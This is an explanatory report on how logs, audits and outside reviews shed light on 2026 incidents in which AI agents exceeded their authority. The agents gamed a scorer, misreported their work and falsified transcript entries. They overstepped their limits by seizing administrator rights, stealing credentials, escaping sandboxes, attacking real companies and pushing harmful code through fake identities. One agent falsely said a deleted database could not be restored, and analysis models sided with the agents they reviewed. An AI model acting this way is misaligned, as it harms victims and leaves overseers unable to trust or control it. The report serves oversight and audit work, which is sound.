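OpenAI's staff received three real alerts between 27 June and 19 July 2026, all about agents in the company's own research systems. The company did not find evidence until 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic and AISI found similar incidents in their own evaluations that month.

Most of these agents were taking security tests with safeguards turned off, so the cases are weak evidence about how an operations agent would behave. They are much better evidence about logs, because the investigators had to rely on whatever records existed.

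### Three alerts at OpenAI

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through a given flaw. OpenAI had cut them off from the internet, but they could install software from an internal package server. In May, agents in training runs had begun to leave each other messages on that server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent doing both.

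According to OpenAI's incident report, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights over the package server at 20:15 UTC on 26 June. By 20:37 they had created two administrator accounts.

| Alert | What triggered it | What the staff did | What agents had already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network | Traced it to the evaluation and advised that the run need not stop | Created the two accounts the evening before |
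| 5 July | The package server broke down, and staff found odd activity while restoring it | Took the server offline, kept its storage and revoked the agents' credentials | Held administrator rights for nine days |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool detected unusual calls related to identities and permissions | Began stopping the runs after 5 hours and 34 minutes | Broken into Hugging Face a week earlier |

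On 27 June, the responders identified the right evaluation and saw that its agents were using the server as a message board. They apparently didn't find the new administrator accounts. A fixed rule could have flagged those accounts within seconds, since an agent in an evaluation has no legitimate reason to create one. Staff found an unauthorized account only because the agents had overloaded the server, so agents that put less load on it might have kept their rights for longer.

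Keeping the server's storage before rebuilding the server was good practice, because a rebuild can destroy evidence. The responders of 27 June had seen the message board, but the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about it or why it mattered. An audit trail should include what responders found and decided, and it should be kept where the next team will read it. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server.

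The third alert, at 12:03, concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. The company regards this attack as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from the company's store of keys and passwords, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Anyone relying on that tool's records from the afternoon would first need to check whether the agents could have altered or interrupted them. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

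### One credential for many agents

By design, many of OpenAI's research workloads logged in to the package server with the same credential, so the credential alone couldn't show which agent had sent a request.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. That probably did little for attribution, because by 9 July agents had obtained anonymous-access tokens valid for a year. A separate key for each run, like the shop's K-590, would have helped only if the service had refused anonymous requests.

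METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three researchers to OpenAI's premises under terms that let the company redact their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The researchers had to identify the agents by tracing messages on the board back to the transcripts in which they were written. The agents had chosen their own names, and the researchers at first took one, PHASEONE, for a phase of a project. They learned that it referred to an agent only on their third visit. A run number assigned by the harness would have prevented this mistake.

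Shared identifiers did help to answer the larger question of whether OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating the same event. On 20 July, the evidence came together as follows:

1. OpenAI examined a file its agents had used and traced it to an account at an outside storage service.
2. Among files preserved from that account, it found Hugging Face credentials, so it contacted Hugging Face.
3. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its response to the intrusion.
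4. Hugging Face also reported that the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account appeared in its own investigation.

The credentials alone would have suggested a link between the intrusions but not proved it, because two attackers can steal the same key. Two unrelated intrusions are very unlikely to also share a server name and a storage account. Neither company needed a complete log to connect the intrusions, but each had to keep exact identifiers and compare them with the other's.

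Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. If OpenAI had searched its outgoing traffic for Hugging Face addresses that day, it might have found the connection three days sooner.

### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort its security signals, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". OpenAI's timeline puts the first agent command on Hugging Face's systems at 16:07 on the preceding Saturday, 11 July, so detection took at most about four days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on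 any day of the week.

In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face describes having to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems. No single event revealed the attack, and the company says the successful path was "hidden inside the noise" of thousands of failed attempts. An agent that tries many approaches leaves plenty of evidence, but a security team that examines each system separately may dismiss all of it.

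Hugging Face then reconstructed what the agents had done and published the result as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). An accompanying animation of the same name shows 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds.

Much of this record came from the agents' own logs. According to the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents had taken over an outside machine and used it as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that machine while trying to stop the intrusion, then matched them with logs from its own platform.

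The matching makes the reconstruction much more convincing, and Dai and colleagues compared a harness's record with an outside one for the same reason. But the matching can confirm only actions that reached Hugging Face. The evidence for the other actions is a partial log from a machine on which the agents had full rights. The figure of 17,613 therefore counts only the actions that Hugging Face recovered, and the true total could be considerably higher.

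Hugging Face also had trouble analyzing the logs. It first sent them to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The shop should find out before an incident whether the model it plans to use will process such logs. Running the model on its own hardware would also keep any passwords in the logs inside the company.

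Hugging Face's own records left open which model was behind the attack and how many agents took part. On 16 July, the company still didn't know the model. A victim also can't easily count the agents using a set of stolen credentials. The summary of Hugging Face's later timeline refers throughout to "the agent", whereas Wijk and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's records that about 700 agents took part.

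The apparent purpose of the attack also depends on which records investigators can read. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning and messages, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their explanation is probably more accurate. A model's written reasoning can be misleading, but other agents acted on the requests and assignments in the messages, so the messages were part of the attack as well as a description of it.

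A small part of the record is independent of both companies. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how a threat-monitoring service found two public repositories that agents were using to store files. The service listed 544 objects and retrieved 510. The upload times span only eight hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of the campaign. They begin at 17:01 on 11 July. This fits OpenAI's timeline, which has agents collecting stolen credentials from a public dataset at 17:58.

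### Transcripts without times

Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 of OpenAI's transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Each had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI told them it couldn't recover within the available time and computing power. The researchers estimated the missing times and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. The estimates are precise enough to show when activity peaked, but they might not be for a case like the shop's, where the approval came ten seconds before the command.

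Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, partly because the containers (the isolated environments the agents worked in) had been reset. An unknown share of them ended too early. Many agents in two batches stopped early on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, and the researchers don't know why.

To estimate how much the transcripts were missing, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If they had found 91 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval would run from 84% to 95%. Any auditor with two records of the same activity can do a similar check.

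However, the 90% figure describes only the message board, because OpenAI selected 1,196 of the transcripts by searching for the board's name. An agent that never used the board would be missing from that set. It might appear in an earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which were chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion.

More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. Wijk and colleagues describe the cases they found as small experiments that were easy to spot, but acknowledge that a successful enough falsification might leave no sign in the transcript. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This could be consistent with the falsified transcripts if the graders and monitors use a different copy from the one the researchers received. An outside reviewer should ask for both copies and compare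 them.

The researchers' copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the package server. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. They think it unlikely that agents altered the copy materially, though they can't rule it out. If the board had been copied every night to storage the agents couldn't reach, the researchers could have checked all but the last day's messages for changes.

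### Logs that nobody had read

Anthropic's cases produced no alert. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the company's review of 141,006 past runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had found six runs in which a model broke into real systems belonging to three organizations. The earliest dated from April, about three months before.

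All six runs involved a test range from Irregular, one of Anthropic's evaluation partners. Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have internet access, and neither company knew.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
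- In one run, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it.
- In another run, an internal research model broke into a third company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic notified the organizations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, though the victims' own logs may well contain traces of them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its post.

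The transcripts contained fairly clear warnings. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the system was real. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A monitor searching for such remarks during the tests might have alerted somebody the same day. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

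The fault also shows that a log should record an agent's actual permissions. In all six runs, a record based on the prompt would have wrongly stated that the agent had no internet access. The harness could instead try to contact an outside address at the start of each run and record the result.

It is still uncertain whether agents entered real systems in only six runs, because an intrusion would be hard to find if the transcript didn't make clear that the target was real. Anthropic's view that the models mostly believed real systems were part of the exercise depends largely on the models' written reasoning.

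In June 2026, an agent accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people. The access came to light in August, after a similar delay. If the only logs of it had been kept for 30 days, most or all could have been gone by then.

### An alert from outgoing traffic

AISI noticed its incident much sooner, through a security alert rather than a monitor designed for agents. On the morning of 28 July, its security team was alerted to data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* states that staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, up to three days before the alert.

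The staff then reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation, using automated scans and expert readers. They counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

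The detection depended partly on luck. The alert went off because the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so an ordinary connection to GitHub would probably have looked normal. An alert based on unusual traffic can miss an agent that misuses a permitted connection. To catch that, the log has to record what the agent did on the site it connected to, and somebody has to compare those actions with the agent's task.

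When people publicly challenged the agent's code, it also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An investigator who visited the project's page afterwards could have been misled, and would have needed the site's edit history or the agent's transcript to see the original. Some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. A reviewer who read only one of those later transcripts might not have understood where the accounts came from, so logs should be searchable by account across runs.

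AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting on real people, or to what extent it believed the situation was a fictional test. AISI's findings so far are mixed.

### A wrong statement about recovery

The best-known case from ordinary work is smaller and older. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, which provides online programming tools. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it not to make any changes. It then told him that the platform's rollback function couldn't restore the data, but Lemkin tried it and it worked.

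Lemkin didn't need a security team or monitor to notice the deletion, because he was working with the agent himself. The false statement about recovery could easily have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because if he had believed it, he might have given up on the data or replaced it with something worse.

The agent also gave explanations for its actions, including that it had panicked. Like an agent's closing message, these explanations can't establish the cause. An investigator would need the agent's input at the time to see whether it still included the instruction.

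The shop's database platform should therefore keep its own list of restore points, which the agent can't change. To find out whether the data is recoverable, an engineer should check that list and try a restore in a test copy. The engineers should also practice this before an incident, since an untested restore point may not work.

### What the case reports can support

None of these reports gives a rate at which agents exceed their authority. They start from incidents that somebody noticed, so they leave out uneventful runs elsewhere and undetected intrusions. Some include numbers that look like rates, but each of those numbers has a problem.

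AISI's rate was 8% (ten of 122 runs). All the runs used one kind of challenge, and in some a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible without going out of scope. The runs also influenced each other through the accounts that agents left behind. Anthropic's rate was about one in 23,500 (six of 141,006 runs), but this mostly reflects how rarely the mistaken internet access coincided with a task that led the model to a real target. At OpenAI, tens of thousands of agents started the tests and about 700 joined the attack. Many joined because they had found messages from the others, so the 700 cases are closer to one large event than to separate ones.

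Another limitation is who wrote the reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each investigated their own agents or their own tests. Hugging Face was the victim and had less reason to play down the attack, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account. Wijk and colleagues come closest to an outside view of the incident, but they didn't examine the alerts or OpenAI's response to them, and OpenAI is almost the only source for both.

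Admissions in such reports deserve more trust than reassurances. OpenAI and AISI had little to gain from revealing, respectively, that staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June and that no monitor was watching the runs. Anthropic offers a reassurance when it classifies its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. The mistaken internet access supports this classification, but Opus 4.7 recognized in four runs that it was in a real system and carried on, which is evidence against the classification.

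The published cases are also self-selected. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish this much detail. A company with worse logs, or less willingness to publish them, would not appear in a comparison like the one below.

| Case | Delay before detection | Lesson for the design of logs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | 9 days from the first administrator account to its discovery | Report every new administrator account at once, and give each run its own credential |
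| Hugging Face's own detection | At most about 4 days | Collect signals from all systems in one place, outside the agent's reach |
| OpenAI's link to Hugging Face | 9 days from the first command on Hugging Face's systems | Record outgoing destinations, accounts and hostnames exactly, so that two companies can compare them |
| Anthropic | About 3 months for the earliest incident | Test what the agent can reach and record the result, and review transcripts during the run |
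| AISI | Up to 3 days | Record actions on outside services, and make accounts searchable across runs |
| Medicare portal | Between 1 and 3 months | Keep logs for longer than a slow discovery takes |
| Replit | Short, because the user was present | Keep restore points and their records where the agent can't change them |

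## Internal audits and outside reviews: what reviewers could see and on what terms

The investigators in these cases started from an incident and looked for its cause. An internal auditor at the online shop may have no incident to start from, and must determine whether the controls on the operations agent worked all year. Outsiders have also reviewed agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, on terms the two companies largely set.

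### An audit programme for the operations agent

An auditor's work programme lists the tests to run and the evidence each one needs. For the operations agent, it could look like this.

| Test | Evidence | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents and credentials | The shop's register, the cloud provider's list of keys, the model provider's bills | A working key that belongs to no registered agent |
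| Permission review | The policy, the rights in force at the cloud provider, the rights the agent used | The agent can create accounts |
| Tracing of actions | Tickets, transcripts, approvals, and logs that come directly from the cloud provider and the database | A database change without an approval |
| Approval step | Attempts in a test copy, settings of the live harness | The harness accepts an approval for 400 and sends 800 |
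| Stop mechanism | A timed exercise in a test copy | The agent's key still works after the stop |

The inventory comes first because the other tests cover only the agents and keys listed in it. If an engineer set up a second agent for a migration and never registered it, the auditor could test the first one thoroughly and learn nothing about the second. The provider's key list and bills help the auditor find unregistered agents because the engineer doesn't write those records.

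For the permission review, the auditor should ask the cloud provider what the agent's credential can do, because the policy shows only the permissions somebody meant to grant. An account can also gain rights indirectly, for example by belonging to a group. In the test copy, the auditor can switch off the harness's checks and try to create an account. If the provider allows it, only the harness was stopping the agent from creating accounts.

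Suppose the agent made 1,200 database changes during the year. The auditor traces them from the database's log back to the requests, and from the tickets and transcripts forward to the effects.

A script can match all 1,200 changes with their approvals, which is much safer than checking a sample. If the approval check was off for all of March and that month's 100 changes had no approval, a random sample of 25 would have an 11% chance of missing all of them. Sampling suits questions that need judgment, such as whether a new limit was a reasonable response to the ticket. If the auditor reads 60 randomly chosen changes and finds none unreasonable, the share of unreasonable changes among all 1,200 is probably below 5%.

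To test the approval step, the auditor submits calls that the harness should hold: one with no approval, one whose value differs from the approved value, and one approved by a trainee. One attempt at each is usually enough for a given version, because this part of the harness is ordinary software. The result applies to the live system only if it runs the same version with the same settings, so the auditor also needs the live settings and their change history. These tests don't show whether engineers read what they approve. To check that, the auditor could plant a plainly wrong request, such as a limit of 40,000, with the harness set to discard it even if someone approves it.

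A test of the stop mechanism should measure the time between the order to stop and the agent's last action in the cloud provider's log. Stopping the harness may not be enough, because the agent's key stays valid for five minutes and a program the agent left running in the background could keep using it. Wijk and colleagues found that in OpenAI's incident, a background program wrote to the agents' message board about three and a half hours after its agent's transcript ends, although the agent was probably still running. The test should include such a program and require staff to revoke the key as well as stop the harness.

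### Staffing, frequency and access

The shop still has to decide who does this work, how often, and what they may see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines these choices for companies that develop the most advanced models. The paper analyzes trade-offs without studying working audit departments, so its ratings are informed judgments rather than measurements.

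| Staffing | Independence | Expertise | Protection of sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | High |
| In-house lead with outside specialists | High | High | Medium |
| Fully outsourced | High | Medium | Low |

Gomez and colleagues think a permanent internal head of audit who can call in specialists gives a company the most flexibility. That would suit the shop too. Its own auditor could do the tracing, and a penetration tester could attack the approval step without seeing customers' data. Their high rating for the independence of outsourced auditors is a little generous, because, as they acknowledge, a firm that also sells consulting or software to its audit client has a reason to be lenient. In-house auditors can lack independence too, so an engineer who helped build the harness shouldn't audit it until some time has passed.

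Companies typically audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two to three years. An agent's model may change several times a year, so the results of an annual behavior test go out of date quickly, while a finding about who may approve changes lasts longer. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend different intervals for different controls. The shop could run the approval-matching script every night, review permissions every quarter, and repeat the stop test after each major change to the harness.

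More frequent audits take more time from the engineers who have to answer questions, and automated audits add a program that somebody has to check. At the shop, the auditor could add a fake unapproved change to the script's input each month and see whether the script raises an alert. After an incident, a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, so the auditor has to order the logs preserved on the first day.

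The paper divides the information an auditor needs into four types. At the shop, structural information would include the policy on approvals, and procedural information would include the harness's documentation. Operational information would include interviews and incident records, and technical information would include the logs and live settings. With only the first two types, the auditor could say that the approval rule is well designed but not whether it worked in March. If a company withholds technical information, Gomez and colleagues want the auditor to offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing information affects the conclusions.

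They also describe ways to share sensitive material without handing it over, such as a closed room or temporary access. OpenAI let Apollo Research read the internal reasoning of its models o3 and o4-mini, with limits on time and rate. The shop's auditor has no comparable access to the company that made the agent's model, so evidence about how and why that model behaves as it does has to come from the developer or from outsiders the developer lets in.

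### Six days inside OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues describe the terms of their review of OpenAI's agents in enough detail for a reader to judge it as an audit engagement.

| Term | What applied |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days over three visits; the original plan was two days |
| Period under review | 26 June to 13 July 2026, defined by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behavior, one of them added by OpenAI |
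| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers |
| Data | Transcripts and a copy of the message board, which OpenAI selected and supplied |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

The most serious restriction was the review's scope, which excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned fixes. It also excluded the agents' earlier activity in May and their later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had reasons for the review's dates, which run from the first time a model gained administrator rights over the package server to the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. But an internal auditor would want to start with the excluded topics. The review provides good evidence of what the agents did but almost none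 about whether OpenAI's controls work.

The free model use is probably less of a conflict of interest than a fee, because the reviewers could use it only for the investigation. But it made them dependent on OpenAI, which set how fast they could analyze the data. At their request, OpenAI raised the limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private report had more than 100, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Such a statement helps readers judge whether the gaps matter, though they have to take the reviewers' word for it.

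The reviewers admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but they also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Its facts and counts are therefore probably more reliable than its choice of what to stress.

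### Tracing messages to their authors

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the reviewers asked for broader data. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day.

During the second visit, the reviewers drew 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could match only three of the 15 to an author in their transcripts. OpenAI searched the same transcripts in more detail and matched six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages on the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. After that, it invited the reviewers back and gave them the 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board.

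With the larger set, the reviewers improved the method and drew another 100 messages.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

From these results, they conclude that the agents in the data wrote well over 95% of the board's messages. That is a reasonable best estimate, but the sample alone doesn't establish it, since 99 of 100 messages attributed to those agents gives a 95% confidence interval from 95% to almost 100%. Their estimate for the share of activity in the transcripts is lower, at a little over 90%. It rests on the 93 messages traced to an action, which give an interval from 86% to 97%. A separate calculation supports this lower estimate and suggests that resets of the agents' containers erased 3% to 4% of their activity.

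The extra data changed the findings as well as the error bars. The reviewers learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified entries in some transcripts. If they had left after the planned two days, they would have based their account on less than a third of the relevant activity. On 3 August they had asked for a broader set of data, but OpenAI preferred to continue with what it had already supplied, since collecting the rest would take much longer. It supplied most of that data only after the tracing had measured how much was missing. Outside reviewers should therefore try to measure how complete their data is in the first few days, while they can still ask for more.

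### When AI systems read the logs

The reviewers had little choice but to use AI because there was so much to read. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 111 hours to read two million tokens. The reviewers delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts for twelve kinds of behavior and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The reviewers then read selected passages themselves.

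GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model.

The reviewers report several kinds of error:

- One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another described differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.
- A search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were real.
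- A search for falsified entries missed several cases that the reviewers knew about.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful code change and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the reviewers asked a second one to check, it replied that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. A bias like this is worse than random error because asking the same model again tends to confirm the mistake.

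The reviewers also couldn't rule out that the analysis agents deliberately misled them. They noticed no lies, but they weren't confident they would have caught one. Using a model from another developer would reduce this risk, though that model could share some of the same blind spots. The reviewers think a human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they could not have done a similar investigation by hand in the time they had.

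Anthropic had a related problem in July, when it used agents to find past runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of runs that staff discovered in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Those runs contained a fourth break-in, from January. Claude couldn't have found it, however carefully it read the 141,000 runs it was given, because the inventory of runs was incomplete.

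Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring about the scale of the problem, but four incidents are a very small test of the search. Finding all four is consistent, within a 95% interval, with a search that detects only 51% of such incidents. The first scan would also miss an agent that exceeded its authority inside Anthropic's own network without leaving any sign of internet access.

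The shop's auditor can measure an AI assistant's reliability before depending on it. If the auditor plants 50 known violations in copies of old transcripts and the assistant finds 45, its detection rate for violations of that kind is probably between 79% and 96%. A person should also read a random sample of the transcripts the assistant cleared. The assistant should give the record number for every finding so that a script can confirm the record exists.

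### METR's work at Anthropic

Anthropic also engaged METR to investigate the break-ins by Claude. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* gives the terms, which are broader than OpenAI's in two respects. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended. If it began on 9 September, when Anthropic announced it, those eight weeks ended on 4 November.

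The list of updates on METR's website on 23 November 2026 did not include a review of the break-ins. It also omitted the August report on OpenAI's agents, so the review could have appeared elsewhere. Two other METR reviews of Anthropic came out that autumn, and either could easily be mistaken for a review of the break-ins. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the November report is separate from the investigation of the break-ins.

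In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's own account of its risks. A November report examined how fast Anthropic's models are improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked on that report from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

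| Review | What the reviewers saw | What the company could remove, and did |
|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues, August | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, nine researchers | Non-public information; removed some technical details and quotations |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Any part, or the whole review; removed nothing |
| METR's November report, according to Infobae | Data on training, computing power and unreleased models; staff interviews | Non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |

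The October review is the only one of the three without redactions, but it relied on the least evidence. A statement that a company "made no redactions" therefore doesn't show how much the reviewers saw. The reviewers for the November report could see far more than their readers can, so the public has to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

### The case for deeper access, and against it

METR wants outsiders to investigate why an agent misbehaved as well as what it did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that investigators would need to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behavior, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar episodes. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changes. The work could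 take weeks or months.

The cause matters to customers. If an agent broke into other systems because of an unusual instruction in a test, the shop can avoid giving that instruction. If training taught the model to behave that way, any company using a related model could have the same problem, and clearer instructions might not be enough.

The August review couldn't settle this for OpenAI's agents. The reviewers had no access to the research model that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which could plausibly explain why so many followed requests on the message board. Testing that explanation was outside the review's scope.

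The companies' reasons for limiting access deserve some weight. OpenAI says it also restricted its own researchers' use of the research model, a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into real systems. But the model still exists in encrypted form, so OpenAI could in principle let investigators run it in an isolated environment.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish writes that the details missing from the November report are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster. He accepts that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to check. His argument is fairly strong for training methods but much weaker for a record of who approved an agent's permissions, because that record wouldn't help a competitor build a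 better model.

Sharing data with outsiders also gives attackers another place to steal it from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but treated both events as near misses. Reviewers who work on the company's premises, as they did at OpenAI, avoid much of this risk because the data never leaves.

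### What insiders and outsiders miss

An internal auditor and an outside reviewer of the same agent would have different evidence and different pressures.

| | Internal auditor | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Period | The whole year, with repeat visits | Usually days or weeks, within agreed dates |
| Systems | Can test live settings, keys and the stop mechanism | Often sees copies that the company chose |
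| Staff | Knows who does what, and hears about workarounds | Meets the people the company makes available |
| Comparison | Knows one company well | Can recognize a fault seen elsewhere |
| Pressure | Employer pays the auditor's salary | Needs the company's cooperation next time |
| Readers | Board and management | Possibly the public, after redactions |

At the shop, the internal auditor is more likely than an outsider visiting for a week to discover the lapse in March, because finding it requires the full change history and perhaps a conversation with the engineer who switched off the approval check. But the internal auditor may have seen the same shared emergency account for years and stopped considering it a problem.

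In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for agents, and in October METR and Redwood Research published a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring. Both tests found vulnerabilities that the companies had missed. These testers could try their own attacks, whereas Wijk and colleagues mostly had to read records of what had already happened.

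## Who checks the auditors and testers

The outsiders who attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring can't tell from their results how many vulnerabilities they missed. The online shop has the same problem. A monitor checks the operations agent, an internal auditor checks the monitor, and an outside reviewer checks the auditor. Somebody would then have to check the reviewer, and so on without end.

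More checkers help a lot if they each look at everything and their mistakes are independent. If each misses 20% of violations, two together miss 4% and three miss 0.8%. But a body that supervises auditors can re-examine only a few of their audits. If it re-examined one audit in 20 and found 80% of the violations the auditor had missed there, the overall share missed would fall only from 20% to 19.2%. Supervision on that scale has to work mainly by making auditors more careful, because they know somebody may read their files.

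### How certifiers and accountants end the chain

Neither auditors nor testers have an infallible final checker. In 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for firms that certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to govern its use of AI. A national accreditation body assesses each certifier, and the accreditation bodies of different countries evaluate one another. The certificate covers only the management system, so a certified company could still have an agent that finds a workaround when it is refused permission.

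Financial auditing relies more on inspection. The US Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Every year, its inspectors visit firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and they visit smaller firms at least every three years. They choose finished audits and read the working papers, which record what the auditor tested, what they found and why they reached their conclusion. US rules also require the lead partner on an audit to hand over after five years and the firm to keep its working papers for seven. Investors can sue an audit firm, and regulators can fine it. Internal audit departments face lighter checks under the IIA's standards, which require an outside assessment at least every five years.

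Of the practices used to check auditors in accounting, keeping working papers probably transfers best to agents. The papers would have to include the usual details of a test report, plus the inputs and transcripts of every attempt, even the failed ones. They may matter even more than in accounting, because the provider could withdraw the model within a year, and an inspector could not repeat the test after that. With good papers, inspection can work much as it does for accounts.

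Rotating auditors is hard because few people can do this work, and each new team has to learn the harness from the beginning. Liability is hard to assign because a correct report of no successful attack in 300 attempts isn't wrong if the 301st succeeds. A court could still ask whether the auditor really made 300 attempts and reported them honestly. Accreditation needs an agreed standard of competent work, which doesn't yet exist for auditing agents with administrator rights.

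### Four levels of assurance

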